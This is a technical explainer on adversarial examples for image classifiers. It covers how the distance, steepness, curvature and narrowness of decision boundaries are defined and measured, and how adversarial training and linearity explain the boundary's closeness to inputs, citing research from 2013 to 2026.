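# Adversarial examples and decision boundaries: how sharp boundaries are found, missed and hidden

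## What a decision boundary is and what makes one sharp

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, as an email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. It divides its possible inputs into regions, each with one answer. Its decision boundaries are the surfaces where regions with different answers meet. An adversarial example is an input that someone has moved across a boundary with a small, deliberately chosen change, so that the classifier now gives a wrong answer even though a person would see no reason for the answer to change. Almost every kind of neural network has this weakness, and much of the work on explaining it, exploiting it and ruling it out concerns where the boundaries lie and what shape they have.

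### Scores, ties and distances

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every digit is therefore a point in 784-dimensional space. The network does a long chain of simple arithmetic on the list and produces one score per category, ten for digits. Its answer is the category with the highest score.

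A classifier gives each category i a score f_i(x) on input x. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between categories i and j as the set of inputs where f_i(x) = f_j(x). When there are more than two categories, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. Ties between lower scores don't affect the answer; for example, if "3" and "8" tie far below "5", the answer is "5" on both sides of the tie. With only two categories, let g(x) be one score minus the other. The boundary is then the set where g(x) = 0, and the classifier gives one answer where g is positive and the other where it is negative.

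*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, stresses that a network's score functions are continuous and that its answer jumps at the boundary only because the last step picks the highest score. A network can therefore switch from "cat" to "dog" while every score changes only slightly.

The boundary distance of an input, also called its margin, is the length of the smallest change that brings it to the decision boundary. Elsayed and colleagues warn against confusing it with the gap between the top two scores, which is also called the margin. A single run of the network gives the score gap, but the distance in input space is intractable to compute exactly for a deep network because it is a minimum over all possible changes. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a large score does not necessarily imply a large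 distance, so a network can be very confident about an input that is right beside a boundary.

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size, and two measures are most common. The L2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has L-infinity size 0.1 and L2 size 2.8. Turning one black pixel fully white has size 1 on both measures, so it is a larger change than the brightening by L-infinity but a smaller one by L2. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason to care about the L-infinity measure. Digital images often store brightness in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every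 pixel changes by less than that.

For one kind of classifier the distance has an exact formula. A linear classifier with two categories multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the results and then adds a constant: g(x) = w·x + b. Its boundary is a flat plane. If x changes by r, the score changes by w·r, and for a given L2 length of r that product is largest when r points along w, where it equals ‖w‖ times the length of r. To bring the score to zero one therefore needs a change of length

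|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and no shorter change will do. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write out the change itself, which is −g(x)w/‖w‖².

A linear classifier with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5 gives the input (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the boundary is 20/5 = 4 units away. The shortest route is to subtract (2.4, 3.2), which leads to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero. The L-infinity distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 20/7 or about 2.86, and lowering both inputs by that amount also reaches the boundary. The sum gains a term with every extra input, which helps explain why boundaries pass so close to images with thousands of pixels.

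A deep network has no such formula, but one can treat the network as linear near x and use the local slope of its scores in place of w. Elsayed and colleagues use the resulting estimate, which is the score gap divided by the size of the local slope difference. This estimate is good only where the scores are close to linear.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image network give a wrong answer while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found one that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (an L2 size of roughly 1.8) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made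 the digits hardly readable to a person but still left 51% of the answers correct. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, had independently used the slope of the detectors' scores to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors, including some built on neural networks. Research on deep image networks began in 2013, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the wider field back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable.

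The result seemed so strange because of its contrast with noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes this contrast geometrically. In a slice of the input space along two random directions through a typical image, the boundary usually appears far away, but along a few special directions it is very close. The distance to the boundary is the minimum over all directions, so the special directions determine it, however rare they are.

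A classifier that separates 3s from 8s must change its answer somewhere between them, and an input may lie close to that place, so a nearby crossing is not always a mistake. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trained classifiers for which the change needed to alter the answer became so large that the altered digit looked like another digit. At that point, in their view, the classifier has found the correct boundary. In an adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although the right answer stays the same. Researchers therefore insist on small changes, as a stand-in for "a person would still call it a 3". Brau and colleagues point out that an answer can also be wrong with no crossing nearby, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood.

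### Steepness and the Lipschitz constant

Distance is only one thing to know about a boundary. Another is how fast the scores change on the way across. The standard limit on this is the Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. For a score g it is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) has the plain version: it is a bound on the slope, so that if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most L times ε. For the linear classifier above, the Lipschitz constant in L2 terms is ‖w‖, which is 5.

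If the score at x is g(x) and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is at least |g(x)|/L away. For a linear classifier, this lower bound is the true distance. For a network, the true distance can be much larger, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and that slope may occur far from x.

L is also hard to determine. It can be bounded with little computation by bounding each layer of the network separately and multiplying the results, but the product grows quickly. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of the image network AlexNet. These ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. With a constant that large, even a wide gap between the top score and the next rules out adversarial examples only within a tiny distance of the input. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large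 bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one proves that there are none within a certain distance.

### Near, steep and narrow

People who call a decision boundary "sharp" can mean different things. A boundary is *near* an input if the boundary distance is small. It is *steep* where the scores change quickly across it. It is *narrow* if it encloses a region of very small volume, so that almost no inputs lie inside. Nearness depends on the input, steepness on the place along the boundary, and narrowness on the whole enclosed region. A boundary often has one of these properties without the others.

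In the linear example, the steepness of the score is independent of the input's distance from the boundary. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 1,000 changes w to (3000, 4000) and b to −5000. The slope rises from 5 to 5,000, and the score of the input (3, 4) rises from 20 to 20,000, which makes the classifier more confident. The boundary doesn't move, so the input is still 4 units from it and just as vulnerable to adversarial changes.

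*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) measures the steepness of a trained classifier's boundary along line segments between random pairs of points. The boundary's thickness is the length of the segment over which the difference in predicted probability between two classes stays between two fixed levels, so a steep boundary is thin. The paper argues that thick boundaries are preferable because a thin one fits easily into the narrow gap between two classes, where it is easier to attack.

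Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal robust classifier has scores that are almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. This is less opposed to the previous view than it sounds, because the danger comes from a transition's closeness to the inputs rather than its sharpness. For example, a sharp transition halfway between the cats and the dogs endangers neither. This is also why Hein and Andriushchenko preferred to bound the slope only in a ball around the input, since a single bound for the whole space would reflect only the sharp transitions.

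A decision boundary can be near an image without the region of wrong answers beyond it being narrow, but the people who discovered adversarial examples did not separate the two at first. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so rare that no test set would contain one, yet scattered so densely that one lies close to every image, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed. They tracked the scores as they moved an image steadily along one harmful direction, and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also found that the boundary stays close to an image across large, continuous families of directions, which contradicts the idea of isolated pockets.

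So the familiar adversarial examples of image networks are close to the original inputs, but the regions they lie in are not narrow. A plane is the extreme case, since a boundary of that shape can pass right beside an input and have half of the space behind it. Narrow regions can still exist, and are very easy to build.

### A region one billionth wide

Most modern networks use some version of a very simple unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, show how three such units make a tent. With a single input number x, a centre a and a half-width d, the function is

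T(x) = [ReLU(x − a + d) − 2 ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − d)] / d

Below a − d, all three units output zero, so T is zero. At a − d the first unit switches on, and T rises with slope 1/d to 1 at x = a. There the middle unit switches on with double weight and makes T fall at the same rate, reaching zero at a + d. The last unit then switches on and cancels the remaining slope, so T stays at zero.

The tent function T becomes a classifier if we output "yes" wherever T(x) is above one half and "no" elsewhere. T(x) is above one half between a − d/2 and a + d/2, an interval of width d, and the decision boundary consists of the interval's two endpoints.

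Now let d be one billionth, and suppose someone tests this classifier on a million numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each number has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in the interval, so the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 1,000. The tester would need about 690 million draws for an even chance of at least one hit. The slope does not help either, because it is exactly zero everywhere outside the tent and so does not show that a tent exists or in which direction it lies. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this problem in their attacks, where following the slope could lead to a flat region and stop there without crossing the boundary.

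The tent is also a hard case for the distance estimates. At an input 0.3 away from a, T is zero and the score is 0.5 below the threshold.

| Method | Calculation | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the function as linear near the input | ½ divided by a slope of 0 | infinite |
| Use the Lipschitz constant, one billion | ½ divided by 1,000,000,000 | at least half a billionth |
| Bound the slope only within a ball around the input | the largest ball in which T is flat | at least 0.3, less one billionth |
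| True value | 0.3 − d/2 | 0.3, less half a billionth |

The linear estimate misses the boundary altogether, and the Lipschitz limit is correct but useless. Only the local bound, which follows Hein and Andriushchenko's reasoning, comes close to the true value. But using it requires knowing the steepest slope at every point of the ball, which amounts to already knowing that the ball contains no tent.

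With one input number, a narrow region has to be steep, because the score must rise and fall within a tiny space. With many input numbers it does not. He and colleagues prove that a bump of this local kind in two or more dimensions takes at least two hidden layers of ReLU units, and that is a modest requirement. One such bump on the 784 pixels of a digit is

B(x) = max(0, 1 − m(x)/d)

where m(x) is the largest difference between any pixel of x and the matching pixel of a chosen centre image. B is above one half inside a cube of side d. Set d to one quarter and the steepest slope is 4, gentler than that of the two-number linear classifier above. Yet the cube fills only about one part in 10^472 of the space of possible pixel values, if the centre is not too close to the edge of that space. No amount of uniform random testing would ever find it. A limit on steepness therefore does not rule out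 narrow regions. It only keeps them from starting too close to an input whose score is well clear of the threshold.

He and colleagues construct these functions by choosing the weights, which shows what a network can compute but not whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar. Still, even the one-dimensional tent makes a clean test result hard to interpret. A million random tests of T, with the slope measured at every one, would give exactly the same readings as a million tests of a function that is zero everywhere in about 998 runs out of 1,000. Can anyone find a boundary like this for a given model and input, and what does it show if the search finds nothing?

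## The measured shape of the boundary around real inputs

Researchers study the decision boundary of an image network near ordinary images, because the space of possible images is too large to map the whole boundary. They start from one image, use a gradient search (one that follows the slope of the network's scores) to reach the boundary nearby, and examine the surface there. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships, horses and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

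### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Curvature is how fast the boundary bends away from a flat surface. Let g be the score of a rival category minus the score of the image's own category, so that g is negative at the image and zero on the boundary. At a boundary point, pick a direction v that runs along the surface. The curvature in that direction is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇g‖)

where ∇g is the slope of g and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. A sphere is an easy check. If g(x) = ‖x‖² − r², the boundary is a sphere of radius r, H is twice the identity matrix, and ‖∇g‖ is 2r. The curvature comes out as 1/r in every direction, so larger spheres are flatter. On most surfaces it varies with direction. The principal curvatures are its values along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which include those of greatest and least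 curvature. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 of them at each point.

With this choice of g, positive curvature means the surface wraps around the image, like a bowl around a marble. Negative curvature means it bulges towards the image and falls away to the sides.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary in two small networks, at the nearest boundary point they could find to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, so the typical boundary is nearly flat with some bulges towards the image.

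The boundary curves in much the same directions from one image to the next. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images, condensed them into a shared list of 200, and found that the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading ones near images they had not used. A random change to an image is expected to have about a quarter of its length within those 200 directions (√(200/3072)). For adversarial changes, the fraction was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other, while for the difference between two random photographs it was only about 0.1. Noise confined to the 200 directions also caused far more mistakes than equally strong noise outside them. The network is therefore most vulnerable in the directions where its boundary is most curved. This doesn't prove that curvature causes the vulnerability, since a flat boundary can also pass very close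 to an image.

A boundary that is flat at one point may curve farther away. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to tell ships from planes and described each picture by only 200 numbers, which made it much easier to find the nearest boundary point. They then drew straight lines between pairs of boundary points. If the boundary had been flat, the network's ship and plane scores would have stayed equal along these lines, but they differed widely.

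Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also tested the linear estimate of boundary distance that Elsayed and colleagues use. The estimate was too short by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images further away. Moving along the slope used in that estimate until the network's answer changed worked much better. The distance found this way averaged 1.06 times the shortest one they had found, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary. So the local slope can give a decent direction to the boundary even when the distance estimated from it is badly wrong. They tested one small network with an unusual activation function, so the exact factors may not carry over to others.

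### Fifty directions at once

The nearest boundary point tells us little about how much of the boundary is close. Paiton and colleagues measured this by looking for many short routes that are all at right angles to one another. For an image x they first search for the shortest change δ₁ that makes the network answer wrongly. They then search for the shortest such change δ₂ perpendicular to δ₁, then for a δ₃ perpendicular to both, and so on. The k-th search is

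minimise ‖δₖ‖ subject to: the answer at x + δₖ is wrong, every pixel of x + δₖ is between 0 and 1, and δₖ · δⱼ = 0 for all j < k.

No one can solve this exactly for a deep network, so Paiton and colleagues minimise 1/ℓ(x + δ) + c‖δ‖ under the same constraints. The cross-entropy loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong, the second grows with the length of the change δ, and a binary search sets the balance c between them.

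They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each category, and stopped at 50 directions per image. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which was trained partly on adversarial examples made against it. The table converts their published accuracies to counts of images.

| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
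|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

*Number of images, out of 100, for which the search reached the boundary within the given distance.*

In the ordinary network, a change of length 0.1 or less is enough to misclassify almost half of the images. Such a change, spread over 3,072 colour values, alters a typical value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The tenth direction is hardly safer than the first, since 89 of the images still reach the boundary within 0.25 along it.

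A single flat boundary could not produce these numbers. The shortest route to a plane is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the plane and never meets it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine rival categories, so nine flat boundaries would allow at most nine mutually perpendicular routes. The limits on pixel values complicate this argument a little, but 50 short routes are far more than flat boundaries would allow, so the boundary must bend around the image somewhere.

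To find out how far away the boundary is between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues searched for it along 100 random mixtures of them. They repeated this with subspaces (the sets of all such mixtures) built from more and more directions. The average distance grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. For one test image, the average distance within the 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. The boundary was usually not much further away between the directions than along them, but in a minority of cases it was much further.

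They also measured curvature, which required replacing the ReLU units with smooth ones. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its boundary consists of flat facets joined at creases, with no curvature within a facet. For the smooth network, Paiton and colleagues computed the shape operator, a matrix s whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. To get the curvatures within a chosen subspace, they computed PsPᵀ, where P projects onto that subspace.

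For 50 images and ten directions each, the boundary was more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. It was also more curved next to an image than at a crossing between two test images. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, and in the ordinary network the average was negative, as in the 2017 measurements. Since this boundary stays close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions but is negatively curved on average, it can't be a smooth bowl and more likely has many bulges that point towards the image, with folds between them.

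Paiton and colleagues say that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, but their new measurements agree with the 2017 ones about the negative bias. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where the true curvature is 1/r. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, leaves out a division by the length of the gradient and gave an average error of about 150,000 on a sphere whose true curvature is 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same omission in one step of their method, but their definition of curvature is the one given above, which passes the sphere test. The criticism is less serious for the other formula, whose average error in n dimensions was exactly 1/(nr) in every case tested. That error would result if all the real curvatures were right and the list also contained a single spurious zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface.

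Each search used to measure the distances in the table is greedy, which means that it takes the shortest route it can find and never goes back to check whether a different choice would have left better routes for later. A better search could therefore find the boundary closer. However, the average distances between the axes may make the boundary look closer than it is, because Paiton and colleagues reported these distances only where the boundary lay within the legal range of pixel values. That was at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably further away in the directions they left out.

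The patterns were similar in a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, but the curvature check on the WideResNet covered only ten images and eight directions. The photographs are tiny, and 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space. Every measurement starts from a gradient search, so none would have found a region with no slope leading to it, like the narrow tent in the previous section.

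### Pockets or broad regions?

The 50-dimensional subspaces are one piece of evidence against the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Such pockets would also be cut off from the rest of their category. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They looked for a path between two images that the network classified the same way, along which the classification never changed. Their algorithm tries the straight line first. If the line leaves the category's region, the algorithm moves the midpoint to the nearest place inside the region and tries again on each half.

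In some pairs, one image was an adversarial example, such as a picture of something else that the network called a puma. In others, one image was random noise, changed slightly so that the network gave it the same label as the other image. The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs of each kind, and for all 1,000 ordinary pairs. It checks a path by sampling points along it, so it could have missed a very thin gap. Still, the result is strong evidence that the images mislabeled as pumas belong to the same region as the real pumas.

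So the typical adversarial example is part of a large, connected region, but such examples may still make up little of the space around an image. A 50-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space has no volume, just as an infinitely thin sheet of paper has none in a room, so a region can extend a long way and still be easy to miss.

Handwritten digits show another way a region can be both extended and thin. Paiton and colleagues repeated their experiments on 500 MNIST digits. Most pixels in these images are already fully black or fully white, so they can change in only one direction. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, 90% of random directions left the legal range of pixel values before they reached the decision boundary. Most of the adversarial digits lay in a thin layer between the boundary and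 the edge of that range. The region of wrong answers may well continue beyond the edge, but no actual image can lie there.

### How well adversarial examples withstand noise

One can test how thick a region is by adding Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ for each pixel, to a point inside it. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) call a point (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies get the same answer as the point itself. The γ-persistence of the point is the largest σ up to which it stays stable, and they mostly use γ = 0.7. If the boundary were a single plane at distance d, a noisy copy would stay on the same side as the original point with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.7-persistence would then be about 1.9d and would add nothing to a measurement of distance, but persistence does add information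 where the boundary bends.

In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, ordinary digits typically had a persistence between 0.35 and 0.83 and adversarial ones between 0.03 and 0.10. On ImageNet photographs of goldfinches, ordinary images were about three times as persistent as adversarial ones in AlexNet and 13 times as persistent in VGG16. In small single-layer networks, adversarial digits were more persistent than ordinary ones. In the network whose training penalised large weights most, adversarial digits had a persistence of 12.2 and ordinary ones 1.9. Fooling this network took a change so large that the altered digit ended up deep inside the wrong region.

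That exception suggests a simpler explanation for the main result. Most attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the boundary, where a point is easy to push back across. Bell and colleagues argue that the boundary's shape also matters. They followed the straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial image that VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting, and persistence dropped right around the boundary. A flat boundary would look the same from both sides, so they conclude that the surface curves in favour of the original category.

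This fits the negative curvatures that the other two groups measured, and the curvature needed is surprisingly small. Noise moves a point partly across the boundary and partly sideways along it. As the point moves sideways, the surface bends away from under it, by an average of

½ σ² (n − 1) κ̄

where n is the number of dimensions and κ̄ the average curvature. Suppose κ̄ is −0.01, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of 100. With 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the surface recedes from the image by about 0.15, while a typical step across the boundary is only 0.1. About 94% of noisy copies of a point exactly on the boundary then get the original answer, where a plane would give 50%. A boundary can therefore be almost flat in every single direction and still be strongly lopsided under noise.

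He, Li and Song (2018), a different group from the He and Li of the tent function, showed in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples aren't fragile by nature. They attacked a defence that makes 100 slightly altered copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Against minimal adversarial examples, the defence recovered the right answer for 95% of digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 photographs. He and colleagues then built examples that had to fool the network both at the point itself and at 19 fixed random offsets from it. Against these, the defence got only 1% of the digits and 5% of the photographs right. The changes to the digits were about twice as large as the minimal ones, but those to the photographs were only 37% larger. For CIFAR-10, then, a region where adversarial examples withstand this kind of noise begins shortly behind the boundary, and minimal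 attacks stop before they reach it.

The boundary around these sturdier examples still differs from the boundary around ordinary images. He and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions around each image, then trained a second network on those distances and the categories beyond the boundary. This network distinguished the sturdier adversarial digits from ordinary ones with 90.4% accuracy. Paiton and colleagues object that the measurements clip any pixel that leaves the legal range, which bends each search away from its intended direction. In their check on 100 digits, no pair of directions meant to be perpendicular was still perpendicular after clipping. This casts doubt on the exact distances, but less on the comparison, because both kinds of image were measured the same way.

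### From sharp regions into flat ones

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, measured the sharpness of the loss at each step of an attack, and continued the attack after the network's answer had changed. Sharpness rose at first, peaked at the boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image into a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they named the "uncanny valley". Their 2024 preprint, *The Uncanny Valley*, reports the same pattern for four architectures on CIFAR-10, where sharpness began to fall around the third of ten steps.

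Sharpness here has a special meaning. It is how strongly the loss bends when one changes the weights of the network's last layer, and not when one changes the image. For a single image it equals

‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

where w is the last layer's weights, pⱼ the probability that the network gives to category j, and φ the list of numbers that the last layer receives. The middle factor explains most of the pattern. With two categories at 50% each it is 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. It is high where the network is undecided and close to zero where it is sure, whether or not it is right. A peak at the boundary followed by a flat region is therefore what the formula predicts for any attack that ends in a confident wrong answer. What the experiment adds is that attacks do end that way, within the usual limits on the size of the change.

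The formula also measures curvature, not slope, so a loss that rises in a straight line counts as flat. With two categories, the loss is log(1 + eᵍ), where g is again the rival score minus the right one. When g is large, the loss almost exactly equals g, so it keeps rising as fast as the scores change while its second derivative approaches zero.

The output probabilities, however, do level off. The probability p of the right answer changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the slope of g, so even if the scores change steadily, p falls quickly at the boundary and hardly at all further on. This alone makes most boundaries steep when measured in probability.

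In a second experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50. As in the linear example of the previous section, this makes the network more confident without moving its boundary. With a factor of 0.5, the loss rose steadily from the first step of the attack. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then rose sharply. Someone who measured the loss only near the original image would conclude that the rescaled network is hard to attack, even though its boundary hasn't moved.

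### What adversarial training changes

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct category, f_θ the network with weights θ, and ε the largest change allowed. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Computing the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so it is approximated with a gradient search, usually projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps that increase the loss, and moves the image back within distance ε of x whenever a step goes beyond that limit.

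A linear classifier shows why this moves the boundary. For such a classifier, the worst change of length ε lowers the score of the right answer by ε‖w‖. In the previous section's example, with weights (3, 4), a correctly classified input 0.5 away from the boundary has a score of 2.5. Ordinary training can reduce the loss by multiplying the weights by 1,000, which raises the score to 2,500 and leaves the boundary in place. With ε = 1, the worst nearby score is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, so the same multiplication lowers it to −2,500 and increases the loss. To bring the loss close to zero, training must move the boundary more than one unit away from the input.

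The same thing happens in real networks, though less completely. Paiton and colleagues used networks trained with ε = 0.5. In the table, the median image's distance to the boundary rises from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1 with this training. But 28 of the 100 images are still within 0.5 of a wrong answer, even though the training was meant to protect images out to that distance. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 95.3% to 90.8%.

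Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, both between the images and, to a greater degree, next to them. The changes that fool the adversarially trained network are easier to see and sometimes make more sense to a person. For example, the search added shapes that looked like wheels to get ships classified as cars. But in the ResNet-50, adversarial training gave eight of the ten categories a more even mix of neighbours, so the nearest wrong answers depended less on which things look alike.

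The extra distance varies by direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured it separately for coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). In an ordinary ImageNet network, the boundary was close along coarse patterns and much further away along fine ones. Adversarial training increased the distance most along the fine patterns, where it was already far larger than the changes used in training. So this training affects the boundary well outside the small ball in the formula, in directions where the formula doesn't require any change.

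Adversarial training can bring the boundary closer in some directions. He and colleagues searched in random directions and found that it had moved the boundary away from CIFAR-10 photographs but towards MNIST digits. The training formula concerns only the worst direction within ε, so it does not keep the boundary far away in typical directions beyond that distance.

The flat region of confident wrong answers usually remains too. Walter and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε and found that attacks needed more steps to reach this region as ε increased. With ε above 5/255 per pixel, a 20-step attack stayed in the sharp part, but a longer attack with a larger perturbation limit reached the flat region in most of the networks.

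Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and estimated the distance for 1,000 images after each pass through the training data. It jumped after the first pass and then fell through most of the remaining 39, including periods when the network was still getting more accurate on new images. Training and test images were equally close to the boundary, and misclassified images were closest. Replacing half of each training batch with adversarial examples removed most of the decline. On MNIST, the average L2 distance with this mixed training was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training.

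Overfitting does not seem to explain the decline in distance to the boundary, because accuracy on new images did not fall at the same time. Nor is the network too small to keep its boundary at a distance, since the same architecture did so under adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues concluded that the closeness comes from training and is not built into the architecture or the starting weights, but they had no proven explanation for it.

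## Why the boundary passes so close to almost every input

Mickisch and colleagues traced the closeness of the boundary to training, but training could have this effect for several reasons. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the arithmetic of long sums, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training images, the way networks store information, and the overall shape of the class regions. Papers often present these explanations as rivals, although several can be true of the same network.

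### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and every weight is either +1 or −1. Each input is then changed by 8/255, or about 0.03, a common L-infinity limit in CIFAR-10 studies. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score shifts by 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the shift has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7, so the score typically moves by less than 2.

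Both changes are the same size in both L-infinity and L2, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far. That factor is √n for n inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. It explains the contrast between noise and adversarial changes without relying on anything specific to deep networks. Linear classifiers also tolerate a lot of random noise, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, and in theory they tolerate more as n grows.

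Deep networks are not linear, but engineers choose units such as ReLU partly because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear classifier should therefore work on deep networks too. Their fast gradient sign method changes every input by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss ℓ:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

The attack takes a single step, without any search. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Random changes also cancelled out in training. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of these adversarial digits wrong, while a network trained on the attack got 17.9% wrong.

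However, a shift of 96 changes the label only if the score was smaller than 96. If every colour value differed from the boundary by 0.1 in the direction of its weight, the score would be 307 and the same attack would fail. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a dataset where a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value. Its images also have 3,072 values, but they are all close to −1 (black) or all close to +1 (white). High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to put the boundary close to an image. Something must also keep the scores of ordinary images small compared with the shift that many aligned changes can produce.

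Real networks are also not exactly linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that attacks with many small steps work much better than a single step, which would not happen if the scores were linear. The 50 perpendicular routes that Paiton and colleagues found around each image also require a curved boundary.

### Rare errors in high-dimensional space

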